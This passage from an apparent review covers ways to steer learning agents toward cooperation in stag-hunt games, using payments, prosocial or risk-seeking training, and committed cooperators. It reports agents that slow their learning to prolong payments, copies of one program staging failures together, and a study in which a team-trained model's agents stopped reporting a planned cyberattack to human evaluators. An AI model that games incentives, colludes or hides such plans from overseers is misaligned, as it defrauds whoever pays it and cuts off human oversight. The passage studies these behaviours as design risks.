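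So far the mediator could see each agent's exact policy. In a second experiment, two agents moved around a grid and could chase a stag together or go for hares. Their policies were neural networks with thousands of parameters, and the mediator saw only their recent movements. When there were payments, the agents learned to chase the stag; otherwise they settled on hares. The mediator still knew how the agents learned, so the experiment shows that payments can work when the mediator sees only behaviour, but not that they work when the learning rule is also unknown.

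### Fitting the learning rule before planning

*Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) describes a mediator that learns how the agents adapt without starting from a list of candidates. The mediator makes small random payments for a short time and records the agents' policies and how fast they are changing. It then fits an equation to these few data points. Many equations would fit, so the mediator only considers those that keep every probability between 0 and 1 and move each agent towards actions with higher payoffs.

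The mediator then uses the fitted equation for model-predictive control, a standard method in engineering. At each step, it works out the sequence of payments that should bring the agents to the target over the next stretch of time, favoring small payments and gradual changes. It makes only the first of these payments, observes the agents again, and recalculates. Errors in the equation therefore have less time to add up.

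In a stag hunt with payoffs 4, 1, 3 and 3, where the tipping point is again two thirds, Canyakmaz and colleagues started two agents hunting stag 40% and 30% of the time. Without payments, both would have ended up hunting hare. After four data points and a short test of the fitted equation, the mediator steered both agents to always hunting stag by about time 8, with no payment above 2. Two other ways of fitting the equation, one of them a small neural network, failed to get the agents there.

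Over 100 starting points, the average cost was about 50 with the method of Canyakmaz and colleagues, compared with about 1,090 for the neural network and 1,270 for the other rival. The rivals cost more because they kept paying without reaching the target, and they ended an average of 0.66 and 0.78 away from it in each agent's probability of hunting stag. Over 50 stag hunts with different payoffs, the average cost of the better method rose to 371, still about a third of the neural network's. (Canyakmaz and colleagues measure cost differently from Huang and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

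The test favoured the method because the method fits polynomials and the agents followed replicator dynamics, which a polynomial describes exactly. With a learning rule that isn't a polynomial, in a game with no stable outcome, the agents ended about 0.1 from the target even after 50 data points. Some of that gap may be due to the game and not the learning rule.

Small random payments also don't reveal behavior that appears only when payments are large. Huang and colleagues tested this with ten agents, some of which learned more slowly once their payments passed a threshold. The mediator didn't know which agents these were or what their thresholds were, which left 59,049 possible combinations. When it chose test payments to tell the types apart, it identified them almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. Steering after 30 steps of random payments left the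 agents much further from the goal than steering after 30 steps of chosen ones.

### Learning the payoffs by paying

All of these methods assume that the mediator knows the agents' payoffs. If it is wrong about them, the payments may have no effect. Suppose the mediator believes that two hare hunters earn 2 each and offers insurance of 2.2, but they really earn 2.5. A lone stag hunter still earns less than a hare hunter, so all-hare remains stable.

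A mediator that can pay agents can learn their payoffs as it goes, but one that can't pay them generally cannot. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a player that tries to influence a learner only through its own moves in the game. If the player doesn't know the learner's payoffs, every method it could use fails against some no-regret learner. Steering becomes possible if the player knows something about how the learner updates its strategy.

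A mediator can use payments to find out the payoffs of any no-regret learner. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the mediator offers a payment for each action. After every round, it lowers the payment for the action the agent chose and raises the other. The payments shift until the agent is indifferent between the two actions, at which point they offset the difference in payoffs.

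In the running example, the mediator would first pay one agent to keep hunting hare and run this procedure on its partner. The payment for stag would settle at 2 more than the payment for hare, so d − b is 2. The mediator would then pay the first agent to keep hunting stag, and the partner's payment for hare would settle at 1 more than its payment for stag, so a − c is 1. These two differences are enough to calculate the tipping point. The number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

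This procedure can't show whether all-stag is worth reaching. If everyone whose partner hunts stag earned 3 less, the payoffs would be 1, 0, 0 and 2. All-hare would then be the better outcome, but the tipping point and the agents' choices would stay the same. The mediator can't tell the two games apart by watching how agents respond to payments, so it has to learn which outcome is better from some other source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore give the mediator its own objective from the start.

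Their mediator learns the payoffs first and steers afterwards, adding a safety margin to the payments for any remaining error. The mediator in Yorulmaz and Başar's *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) mixes rounds of learning with rounds of steering, and needs to see only the path of play. It spends about 1,000 of the first 10,000 rounds learning, and about 32,000 of the first million. In the other rounds, it recommends an action to each agent and pays those who follow it, improving its recommendations as it learns more about the payoffs. Over T rounds, average payments shrink like T^(−1/8), as in Zhang and colleagues' scheme for known payoffs, and the shortfall from the mediator's best outcome shrinks like T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

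Yorulmaz and Başar tested the method on a stag hunt with payoffs 1, 0, 0.7 and 0.6, where the tipping point is again two thirds. The agents began following the mediator's recommendations almost immediately. The first recommendations were close to random, so both agents initially moved towards hunting stag half the time. As the recommendations improved, the agents moved together to always hunting stag. The mediator's objective was the agents' average payoff, which it knew for every outcome, so it had more information than a planner who knows nothing about the payoffs.

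Both methods assume that agents learn separately for each signal the mediator sends. The mediator sends a new signal at the start of each test, so the agents respond as if they had no earlier experience. Otherwise, an agent's reaction to one payment would carry over into the next test. The assumption suits software built to learn this way, but people and language-model agents with a memory of past rounds may not. Yorulmaz and Başar call relaxing this assumption an important direction for further work.

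### Noisy observations and agents that exploit the payments

The mediator of Canyakmaz and colleagues needs only four data points, but each one is an exact reading of the agents' policies. A planner who sees only actions has to estimate those policies. In the running example, when 60% of the population hunts stag, that share changes by about half a percentage point in a tenth of a unit of time, while an estimate from 100 observed choices has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. The planner would have to take readings much further apart or collect far more of them. The grid-world mediator avoided the problem by training on simulated agents beforehand, which is possible only if the planner can simulate the agents accurately.

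Agents that never stop making mistakes aren't no-regret learners, so the guarantee that payments will shrink doesn't cover them. If agents chose the better action only 83% of the time, as the language models that Liu and colleagues tested did on average, each would collect about 0.42 per round with insurance of 3, for as long as the scheme ran.

Agents might also exploit the payments on purpose. Huang and colleagues call agents that learn more slowly when payments are high "avaricious", because slow learning prolongs the payments. Their mediator steered these agents nearly as well as a mediator that knew their types in advance. But the agents followed a fixed rule from a list the mediator already had, whereas agents that understood the scheme could change their behaviour in response to it.

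The large payments that sequential tasks may need make it far more profitable for agents to stage failures together. A payment of 8 in a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 corresponds to 32 in the running example, so two agents taking turns to desert each other would earn 35 per round between them instead of 8. No-regret learners would eventually stop alternating, because each would do better by hunting stag in every round while the other continued to alternate. Copies of one program, or agents with the same owner, could have a common interest in continuing.

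Insurance limits what agents can gain by exaggerating their needs. While the mediator is learning the payoffs, an agent could hold out for a higher payment so that the mediator overestimates what a lone stag hunter loses and sets the insurance too high. But nobody collects the insurance once everyone hunts stag, so the agent then gains nothing from the exaggeration. This works only if the insurance stays below 5, the limit above which agents can profit by staging failures. A mediator that learns the required payment from the agents' behaviour therefore needs a cap that they can't influence.

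## Training some agents to value others' payoffs or to accept risk

Subsidies, fines and insurance change what an agent earns by hunting stag. A developer who trains the agents can instead change how an agent values its payoffs. The agent can learn to count its partner's payoff as well as its own, or to value a gamble at more than its average payoff. Either change lowers the agent's personal threshold, the share of stag hunters it needs to see before it prefers stag. In the running example, a selfish, risk-neutral agent has a personal threshold of two thirds, the same as the tipping point.

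### Counting the partner's payoff

An agent with prosociality α values an outcome at (1 − α) times its own payoff plus α times its partner's. At α = 0 it is selfish, and at α = 1/2 it weighs both payoffs equally. In the running example, the values differ from the payoffs only when the two agents act differently:

| | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You play stag** | 4 | 3α |
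| **You play hare** | 3 − 3α | 2 |

If a share x of partners hunt stag, stag is worth 4x + 3α(1 − x) to the agent and hare is worth (3 − 3α)x + 2(1 − x). The difference is 3x + 3α − 2, so the agent prefers stag when x is above (2 − 3α)/3. This threshold is one half at α = 1/6, one sixth at α = 1/2, and zero at α = 2/3.

A prosociality of α therefore has the same effect on the agent's choices as a subsidy of 3α, but the planner pays nothing. A prosocial agent that hunts stag alone still earns 0, so the agent bears the loss.

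Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer give the general formula in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. The personal threshold is ((d − b) − α(c − b)) / ((a − c) + (d − b)), which falls as α rises and reaches zero at α = (d − b)/(c − b). They prove that in any two-player stag hunt with c at least as large as d, the basin of attraction of all-stag grows with either player's prosociality. If one player's α is high enough, all-stag is the only outcome, because that player hunts stag whatever its partner does and the partner learns that stag is the best reply.

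The required α is uncomfortably high. An agent that switches from hare to stag against a hare hunter loses 2 and its partner gains 1, so the pair's total falls from 4 to 3. An agent that weighs both payoffs equally won't switch, because switching is only worthwhile to an agent that cares at least twice as much about its partner's payoff as its own. If a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever its partner hunts (c = d), the required α is 1, so the agent has to ignore its own payoff completely.

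Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly keep α ≤ 1/2 because, above that level, an agent can learn behaviour that is bad for itself and for the group.

### Where one prosocial agent is enough

At α = 1/2, a prosocial agent makes all-stag more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose two agents each start with a random belief, between 0 and 100%, about how likely the partner is to hunt stag. If both beliefs are above the agents' personal thresholds for hunting stag, they end up at all-stag, and if both are below, they end up at all-hare. If only one is above, the outcome depends on which agent changes its mind first.

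| Pair | Certain to reach all-stag | Certain to reach all-hare | Depends on the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| One with α = 1/2 | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Both with α = 1/2 | 69% | 3% | 28% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this with pairs of policy-gradient learners in a game where a shared stag was worth 2, a hare was always worth 1, and the payoff for hunting stag alone varied. One prosocial agent worked almost as well as two. Setting α = 1/2 halves the personal threshold in this game, so it is below one half no matter how low the payoff for hunting alone is. If both learners start out choosing at random, the partner therefore already hunts stag often enough to make stag the better choice for a prosocial learner.

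They then tested groups of five, in which each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents are connected only to a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group reached all-stag. Each outer agent has only one partner, so it is in the same position as the selfish agent in a pair.

When every agent was connected to every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. A selfish agent in the running example would need three of its four neighbours to hunt stag, and one prosocial neighbour provides only one of those three. In some of these groups, even several prosocial agents didn't help.

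Prosociality did worst in the weakest-link game. Five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each earns A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high, they coordinated poorly on the best outcome.

Simple arithmetic may explain this. Raising effort by one level lowers a selfish agent's payoff by 1. An agent that gives half its weight to the group's average payoff counts that loss as 0.6, because the average falls by only a fifth as much. But going from 4 to 5 brings a gain only if all four others choose 5, which happens about once in 1,300 rounds when they choose at random. A selfish agent would need an A of about 1,300 to make the extra effort, and a prosocial one would still need about 780.

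The same problem appears in games where cooperation takes a sequence of moves. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of neural networks on four such games:

- **Markov Stag Hunt.** Two agents on a 5 × 5 grid can pick plants for 1 point each or step on a stag together for 5 points each. An agent that steps on the stag alone loses points, and the stag moves towards whichever agent is closer.
- **Harvest.** An agent can pick a young plant for 1 point, or wait until it matures, when picking it gives 2 points to both agents.
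- **Escalation.** Two agents earn 1 point each for every marked square they step on together. If one leaves the path, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak.
- **Escalation Pong.** In this version of the Atari game, both agents earn a point for every hit, and an agent that drops the ball costs the other more the longer the rally has lasted.

Prosocial agents did better in all four. The effect was weakest in the Markov Stag Hunt and in the riskiest versions of Harvest.

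One prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, random play often leads agents to a mature plant, and if one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearer agent, which tends to step on it by accident while its partner is elsewhere and take the penalty. Even a prosocial agent therefore learns to avoid the stag. When both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to join the hunt to save its partner from the penalty.

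In another version, where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it if the penalty for hunting alone was fairly large, because they almost never reached it together by chance. Prosociality changes how an agent values a successful hunt, but the agents still have to achieve one by chance during training.

### Gifts between selfish agents

Prosocial training requires a developer who can change an agent's reward. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, tested a weaker intervention that leaves the agents selfish. Each agent can add a gift to its action, which transfers a fixed amount of its own reward to its partner.

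A gift lowers the giver's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does, so a selfish agent always does better without giving. Wang and colleagues prove that in a game played once, nobody gives in equilibrium and the option to give adds no new equilibria. Gifts can therefore matter only while the agents are still learning.

They trained pairs of deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action, on a game where a shared stag was worth 2 and a hare was worth 1 whatever the other agent did. The payoff for hunting stag alone was −2, −6 or −10, and a gift was worth 10. The percentages below are the shares of 1,024 runs in which all agents came to hunt stag. In the groups of three and four, the payoff for hunting stag alone was −6, and every agent played with every other.

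| Game | Tipping point | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: −10 | 92% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Alone: −6 | 88% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Alone: −2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Three agents | 88% | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four agents | 88% | 5.1% | 7.4% |

Gifts helped when hunting alone was heavily penalized, but did slight harm when the penalty was smaller. They also helped less as the group grew. Even in the best case, almost four in five pairs ended up hunting hare.

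Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to gifts reducing the risk of hunting stag. I doubt this, because an agent receives the gift whether it hunts stag or hare, so the gift doesn't move the tipping point. Requiring a deserter to compensate its partner does move it.

A more likely cause is the way agents learn to stop giving gifts. In Wang and colleagues' theoretical gradient calculation, gifts lower the agent's average payoff, so both actions without a gift do better than average. Learning then strengthens whichever of these the agent already uses more. An agent that leans towards stag is pushed further towards it, even if stag doesn't yet earn more than hare.

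With large enough gifts, each agent's dividing line would move towards one half, and about a quarter of random starting pairs would have both agents leaning towards stag. That is close to the 19% to 22% in the table, which barely changes with the penalty for hunting stag alone. The match may be a coincidence, though, because the deep Q-networks learned by a different rule.

Gifting works only if the developer can add an action to the game. In a repeated game, it can also create new equilibria, such as one where an agent cooperates only if it receives a gift.

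### Agents that accept risk

An agent that likes risk needs to see fewer stag hunters before it joins them. Reversing the sign in the earlier formula for risk aversion makes a gamble worth (1/β) log E[exp(β × payoff)], where a positive β means that the agent seeks risk. At β = 0.5, a coin flip between 4 and 0 is worth about 2.9 instead of 2.

The personal threshold is then

τ(β) = (e^(βd) − e^(βb)) / (e^(βa) − e^(βc) + e^(βd) − e^(βb)).

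The table shows how much prosociality or risk-seeking an agent in the running example needs to reach a given threshold:

| Personal threshold | Prosociality α | Risk parameter β |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 1.23 |
| 0% | 0.67 | impossible |

Risk-seeking can't bring the threshold to zero, because an agent whose partners all hunt hare gets 0 for certain from stag and 2 for certain from hare. All-hare therefore remains an equilibrium however much the agents like risk, and something else, such as mistakes or a temporary subsidy, has to produce the first few stag hunters.

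Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, study populations in which everyone has the same attitude to risk and occasionally makes mistakes. When the equilibrium with the best outcome is not the one with the safest action, as in the stag hunt here, a large population spends almost all its time in all-stag if β is above a single cutoff and in all-hare if β is below it. In the running example, the cutoff is about 0.28 if all mistakes are equally likely, and about 0.42 if agents are less likely to make mistakes that lose more payoff.

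Experiments with learning agents agree in part. Among the pairs that Gonzales and colleagues trained, the less risk-averse ones learned to hunt stag.

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, trained a standard learner and two modified versions on a repeated stag hunt. The version they call risk-seeking hunted stag more than 92% of the time, compared with about 63% for the standard learner and about 10% for the version they call risk-averse. The labels are inconsistent, though, because another test in the paper calls the setting that hunted stag most often here risk-averse. In that test, its cooperation falls to about half when the partner is very noisy. The opponent in the main experiment acted at random and didn't learn, so the result doesn't show that a risk-seeking agent can bring a learning partner to stag.

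### How many agents to change, and by how much

A planner may control only some of the agents. In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) use the payoffs of the running example to study how many agents the planner has to make risk-seeking for all-stag to be stochastically stable. A stochastically stable state is one the population settles in over the long run when mistakes are rare.

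If training raises β to 2 for n agents in a risk-neutral population of 100, those agents have a threshold of 2%, so three accidental choices of stag are enough to make all of them switch. The n agents then hunt stag while the rest hunt hare.

The unchanged agents still need to see 67 stag hunters. Moving from the split to all-stag therefore takes 67 − n slips, and moving back takes 34. All-stag prevails in the long run only if 67 − n is less than 34, so n has to be at least 34.

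In a large population, the share of changed agents must exceed 2τ − 1, where τ is the unchanged agents' threshold. If τ is two thirds, more than one third of the agents must be changed. Making the changed agents even more willing to accept risk doesn't reduce this share, because it depends on the unchanged agents' threshold.

The change to each agent must also be large enough. If β is above about 0.57, the changed agents' threshold is below one third, and changing just over a third of the population is enough. At β = 0.5, their threshold is 37%, and the planner has to change about three quarters of the agents. Below β = 0.28, no share is enough, since even the changed agents hunt stag only when more than half the population does.

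The planner could also leave the 100 agents as they are and add new risk-seeking ones. This takes 51 new agents instead of 34 changed ones, because changing an agent also removes a cautious one.

Risk attitudes affect these conditions only by changing agents' personal thresholds, so the conditions should also hold for prosocial agents. In the running example, 34 agents with α = 1/2, whose threshold is one sixth, would be enough.

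#### How long it takes

The figure of 34 applies to the very long run. Mohammadi and colleagues don't calculate how long the transition takes, and it can take far too long to be useful. In the earlier example of 100 agents with a 10% slip rate, a population with 34 changed agents would reach 67 stag hunters less than once in a quadrillion rounds. With 60 changed agents, reaching 67 would take about 500 rounds.

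A planner who wants the change to happen soon should therefore train a share of agents close to the unchanged agents' threshold, about two thirds here, or push the population over the tipping point in some other way. Changing a third of the agents still reduces the push needed. Once the 34 are hunting stag, for example, a temporary subsidy only has to get another 33 to switch.

#### When the population splits

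Changing too few agents can be worse than changing none. At β = 2, a population with between 4% and 33% changed agents spends almost all its time in the split state. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues with 30% risk-seeking agents and 70% risk-averse ones, the average payoff is 1.97, compared with 2 in all-hare and 4 in all-stag. Every agent would be better off in all-stag, even when payoffs are judged by its own attitude to risk.

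The split is also hard to leave. With 100 agents, it takes 3 slips to move from all-hare to the split and 28 to move back. It takes 13 slips to move from all-stag to the split and 58 to move back.

The average loss is small, but the risk-seeking agents bear it, earning 1.2 per round while the others earn 2.3. If the operator replaces agents that earn little, or if agents copy those that earn more, the stag hunters will be the first to be replaced or to change strategy. The average returns to 2 only when one agent in three hunts stag.

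The analysis covers only two attitudes to risk at a time. Real populations probably have many different thresholds, and stag hunters with low thresholds may lead agents with slightly higher ones to hunt stag too, so the minimum shares could be quite different.

### What the planner needs, and when prosocial agents are exploited

All of these methods avoid payments, but the planner has to control how at least some of the agents learn, which a regulator usually can't do.

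Prosocial training also requires access to the partners' payoffs, which Ganguly and colleagues describe as privileged. A developer whose agents trade with another company's agents may not have that access. Training an agent to seek risk requires only its own payoffs.

Prosociality can also slow learning in large environments, where an agent's actions usually have little effect on others' payoffs, so adding those payoffs to its reward mostly adds noise. Peysakhovich and Lerer also note that an agent does better to be selfish if its partner won't adapt. In the running example, an agent with α above 2/3 would lose 2 in every round against a partner that always hunts hare.

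The most serious objection is that the game may not be a stag hunt. Suppose the planner thinks that hunting hare against a stag hunter pays 3, but it really pays 5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. An agent with α = 1/2 now prefers stag whatever its partner does. If its partner hunts hare, the agent values stag at 2.5, half of its partner's 5, and hare at 2. If its partner hunts stag, the agent values stag at 4 and hare at 2.5.

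The prosocial agent hunts stag whatever its partner does. A selfish partner learns to hunt hare and earns 5 per round, while the prosocial agent earns 0. Two selfish agents would have earned 2 each.

In the real stag hunt, the same agent would stop hunting stag if fewer than one in six of its partners hunted it. The larger temptation makes the agent more willing to be exploited, because it values the partner's gain. A population of only such agents would also cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so the danger is greatest where selfish agents can join.

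Risk-seeking agents don't have this weakness, because in the prisoner's dilemma hare has a higher payoff than stag whatever the partner does, so no attitude to risk makes stag attractive. But an agent trained to like gambles may also take bad ones in other tasks.

Evolution can favour prosocial agents in a stag hunt if others can recognise them. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) simulated agents that inherit a level of altruism, defined like α, and reproduce according to their real payoffs. Each agent knows its partner's level and plays an equilibrium of the game given how both agents value the outcomes. An agent above the level (d − b)/(c − b), which is 2/3 in the running example, always cooperates.

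In their stag hunt, these altruists took over the population. Partners could see that the altruists would cooperate and cooperated in return, while less altruistic pairs sometimes failed to coordinate. The payoff was 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. When the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rose above 3, the game became a prisoner's dilemma and defectors appeared. Above 4, the altruists no longer dominated.

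The result depends on agents seeing each other's altruism perfectly. A developer could approximate this by letting partners verify how an agent was trained. Without proof like this, selfish agents could pretend to be altruists.

### Shared rewards for language models

Rewarding every language-model agent in a team for the team's total result is a form of prosocial training. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on 147 kinds of task. Up to nine copies of the model worked together, one as chief executive and the others as specialists.

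The training improved the teams' results at their tasks, but in a separate stag hunt test, the model's share of stag choices fell from 98% to 56% over the course of training, and the model reasoned more about the safe payoff. Agents that learn to pursue a shared reward may still try to protect themselves in a new game with individual payoffs. A developer therefore has to test for stag hunting directly, in the setting where the agents will work.

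An agent can also value its team's result without valuing the interests of people outside the team. Zarov and colleagues put the model in a simulated scenario where other agents were planning a cyberattack. The model never took part, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the plan to the human evaluators fell from 77% early in training to 0% at the end. They suggest this may be because agents got no reward for reporting to outsiders, though their experiments don't isolate that cause.

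## Committed cooperators and who meets whom

A committed cooperator plays stag whatever the others do, whereas an agent trained to have a low personal threshold still gives up on stag when too few others hunt it. A planner can program some software agents to be committed cooperators, or hire people to act as them, without changing anyone else's payoffs or training. The number needed to move the population to cooperation depends on how the other agents respond and whom they meet.

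### Floors and ceilings

If everyone else plays the exact best reply to the population's stag share, they won't switch to stag until that share is above the tipping point. In the running example, committed cooperators therefore have to make up more than two thirds of the population. Once the others hunt stag, the planner can release the committed agents.

Payments that lower the tipping point lower this number by the same amount. With insurance of 1, for example, just over half the population has to be committed.

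In *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, committed cooperators set a minimum for the share of agents hunting stag, and permanent defectors set a maximum. If permanent defectors make up more than a third of the population in the running example, the maximum is below two thirds and the population cannot reach all-stag. With 40% permanent defectors, hunting hare yields 2.6 and hunting stag yields 2.4 when everybody else hunts stag, so the others drift back to hare and only the committed cooperators keep hunting stag.

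Even a smaller share of permanent defectors makes the transition harder. If 20% of agents never hunt stag, the transition requires 83% of the rest to do so. A subsidy can sustain cooperation despite more defectors, but the planner can't withdraw it while they remain. If 40% are permanent defectors, keeping the other 60% hunting stag would require the planner to pay each stag hunter slightly more than 0.2 per round, or about 0.12 per agent, indefinitely.

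Committed cooperators who are too few to tip the population on their own can still shorten the wait until chance tips it. Adding random noise to the stag share in the model gives an estimate of how long the population takes to cross the tipping point. In the running example, the logarithm of the waiting time is roughly proportional to (2/3 − n)², where n is the committed share. Committing a third of the agents cuts that logarithm to a quarter, so a wait of 10,000 units of time would fall to about 10.

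The same paper tests committed agents on a 20 × 20 grid, where agents have to reach a stag together and each can catch only one animal. The others watch their movements, guess their targets and plan accordingly. The effect depended on how many hunters a stag required:

| Hunters required | Effect of adding committed stag hunters |
|---|---|
| 2 | lowers the group's payoff |
| 3 or 4 | a few help, many do harm |
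| 5 or 6 | the more, the better |
| 7 or more | nothing until there are enough of them |

When two hunters were enough, the planning agents could coordinate by themselves, and agents that refused to change targets only hindered them. Shorter episodes needed more committed agents, because the others had less time to work out what the committed ones were doing. At most difficulty levels, the most strongly committed agents also earned less than the more flexible ones.

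An agent can also commit itself to a plan. When a stag needed four hunters and gave each of them a payoff of 50, against 1 for a hare, agents that planned once and never reconsidered reached 78% of the normalized group payoff, compared with 72% for agents that replanned at every step. When the stag's payoff was 10, the committed agents did worse, reaching 51% compared with 61% for the replanning agents. Replanning agents often abandon a joint hunt over a passing doubt, which loses them much only when the stag is valuable.

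### How a cascade starts with fewer

The two-thirds requirement assumes that all the other agents have the same personal threshold. If thresholds differ, the committed agents only have to persuade those with the lowest thresholds, who then help persuade those with the next lowest.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled riots and protests this way. *Modelling social norms* writes his rule as a recurrence, in which the next share of participants is F(x), the proportion of people whose thresholds are below the current share x. With a committed share k, the recurrence becomes

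next x = k + (1 − k) F(x).

Suppose the other agents' thresholds are spread evenly around the same average of two thirds. The committed share of the population then has to exceed only the lowest threshold. If the thresholds run from one third to 100%, just over a third of the population has to be committed, half as many as before. If they run from 50% to 83%, just over half has to be.

A cascade is slow when the share of committed cooperators is only just large enough to start it. If thresholds range from one third to 100%, the stag share takes about 165 rounds to reach 99% with 35% of agents committed, and 21 rounds with 45% committed.

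A gap in the distribution of thresholds can also stop cooperation from spreading. Suppose 35% of the same population is committed, but every agent whose threshold was between 50% and 60% now has a threshold of 80%. The share of cooperators climbs to 51% and stays there, because no agent has a threshold between 51% and 60%. The average threshold rises only from 67% to about 70%, so a planner who knows only the average can't predict that cooperation will stall. Moving a few agents' thresholds into the gap may work better than adding committed agents at the start.

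Thresholds can differ even among agents with the same preferences. According to *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, thresholds vary widely when people become active through contact with others in a network.

### Experiments with committed minorities

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name.

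In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end, compared with 72% to 100% in the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and most of the other participants adopted the new name only in the group with the extra one.

In this game, switching names becomes the better reply when half of one's partners use the new name. The critical share is far lower because people remember only some of their encounters. In the paper's model, each person chooses the name that would have done best against roughly their last dozen partners. Some people happen to meet several confederates in a row and switch, which makes others more likely to switch. The confederates never switch back, so these chance switches accumulate. In a large population, the model's critical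 share is about 24%.

Under the same rule in a stag hunt, an agent in the running example with a memory of 12 partners hunts stag only if more than eight of them did. If it tosses a coin when exactly eight did, the critical share of committed cooperators is about 43%. That is much less than two thirds, but nearly twice the share needed to replace a name.

Changing a name is easier than switching from hare to stag because names are interchangeable. Someone who adopts a new name too early loses as much as someone who keeps the old one too long. In the stag hunt, a lone stag hunter gives up 2, while a hare hunter who misses a shared stag gives up only 1. The 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to moving a population away from a safe action, and Centola and colleagues don't expect it to be universal.

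Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a change that made people better off. Their 1,020 participants formed 54 societies, most with 20 members, who met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but over time a growing number earned more from green, until everyone did. Pairs who chose different colors paid a penalty, which was largest for the first people to leave blue.

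A member's personal threshold in this game is

0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ) b/p,

where b is the gain from choosing the preferred color, p is the largest possible penalty, and γ is the number of rounds by which the member expects their own switch to speed up the change. The tipping point is the threshold of someone who expects no such effect (γ = 0).

| Tipping point | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|
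| 23% | 5 of 6 |
| 30% | 6 of 6 |
| 43% | 0 of 6 |
| set by the members, 40% on average | 1 of 6 |

The fourth group chose its own penalties and set them too high, apparently to avoid the cost of the transition. The threshold model predicted the outcome in 23 of these 24 societies. With a tipping point of 43%, nobody switched to green, even though everyone eventually preferred it and knew that the others did too. The running example has a much higher tipping point, two thirds, so its population is unlikely to produce its own first movers.

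These societies had no confederates, so the first movers were volunteers. They tended to be more risk-tolerant and less conformist, and most would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. In another condition with a tipping point of 43%, Andreoni and colleagues offered a reward to the four people who had chosen the winning color for longest. Every society then formed a group of early movers, but only three of six crossed the tipping point. The reward went to the most willing people and did nothing for those who would have to switch next for a cascade to continue.

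#### Populations of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a naming game with groups of 24 or 48 copies of a language model. Two agents each picked one of two letters, and each gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Groups starting from scratch tended to settle on one letter, the "strong" one. The experimenters then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other.

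| Model | Committed share needed to replace the strong letter | To replace the weak letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 13% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 46% |

The zero means that the population abandoned the weak letter without any committed agents. The two letters had the same payoff, and single agents with no memory showed no significant preference. The preference emerged over the first few interactions, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed it.

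Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with small open-weight models and committed shares between 10% and 40%. Of the nine models that formed a convention and went through this test, two abandoned it at 20%, two at 30%, three at 40%, and two not at all. In the same benchmark, one model cooperated 58 percentage points less in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the prompt listed the same two actions in the opposite order. Newer models may behave differently, so a planner has to measure the critical share with the model and prompt in use.

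Language models don't respond exactly to unequal payoffs either. In *NetworkGames* (2025), agents with assigned personality types played a stag hunt with payoffs 5, 0, 3 and 1. The tipping point is one third cooperating, but the agents cooperated only 52.7% of the time on average. Such a population may need more committed agents than its payoffs suggest, or it may already have enough agents that lean towards stag.

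### Always cooperating or mirroring the partner

AI agents that always cooperate can raise the average level of cooperation without persuading anyone. Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated this in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*. In the game, each member of a group can put 1 into a pot. The pot grows by a factor R and everyone gets an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. In a group of five, a contributor gets back R/5 of its own contribution, so it recovers the full amount only if R is at least 5.

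Hintze and Adami replaced a share ρ of each player's neighbours with AI agents and let the players' strategies evolve under three rules:

- **The agents always cooperate.** The critical R stayed at 5. The agents' payments benefit contributors and free riders equally, so they don't change which choice is better.
- **Each player controls the agents around it.** Players evolved to make the agents contribute while contributing nothing themselves, and the critical R again stayed at 5.
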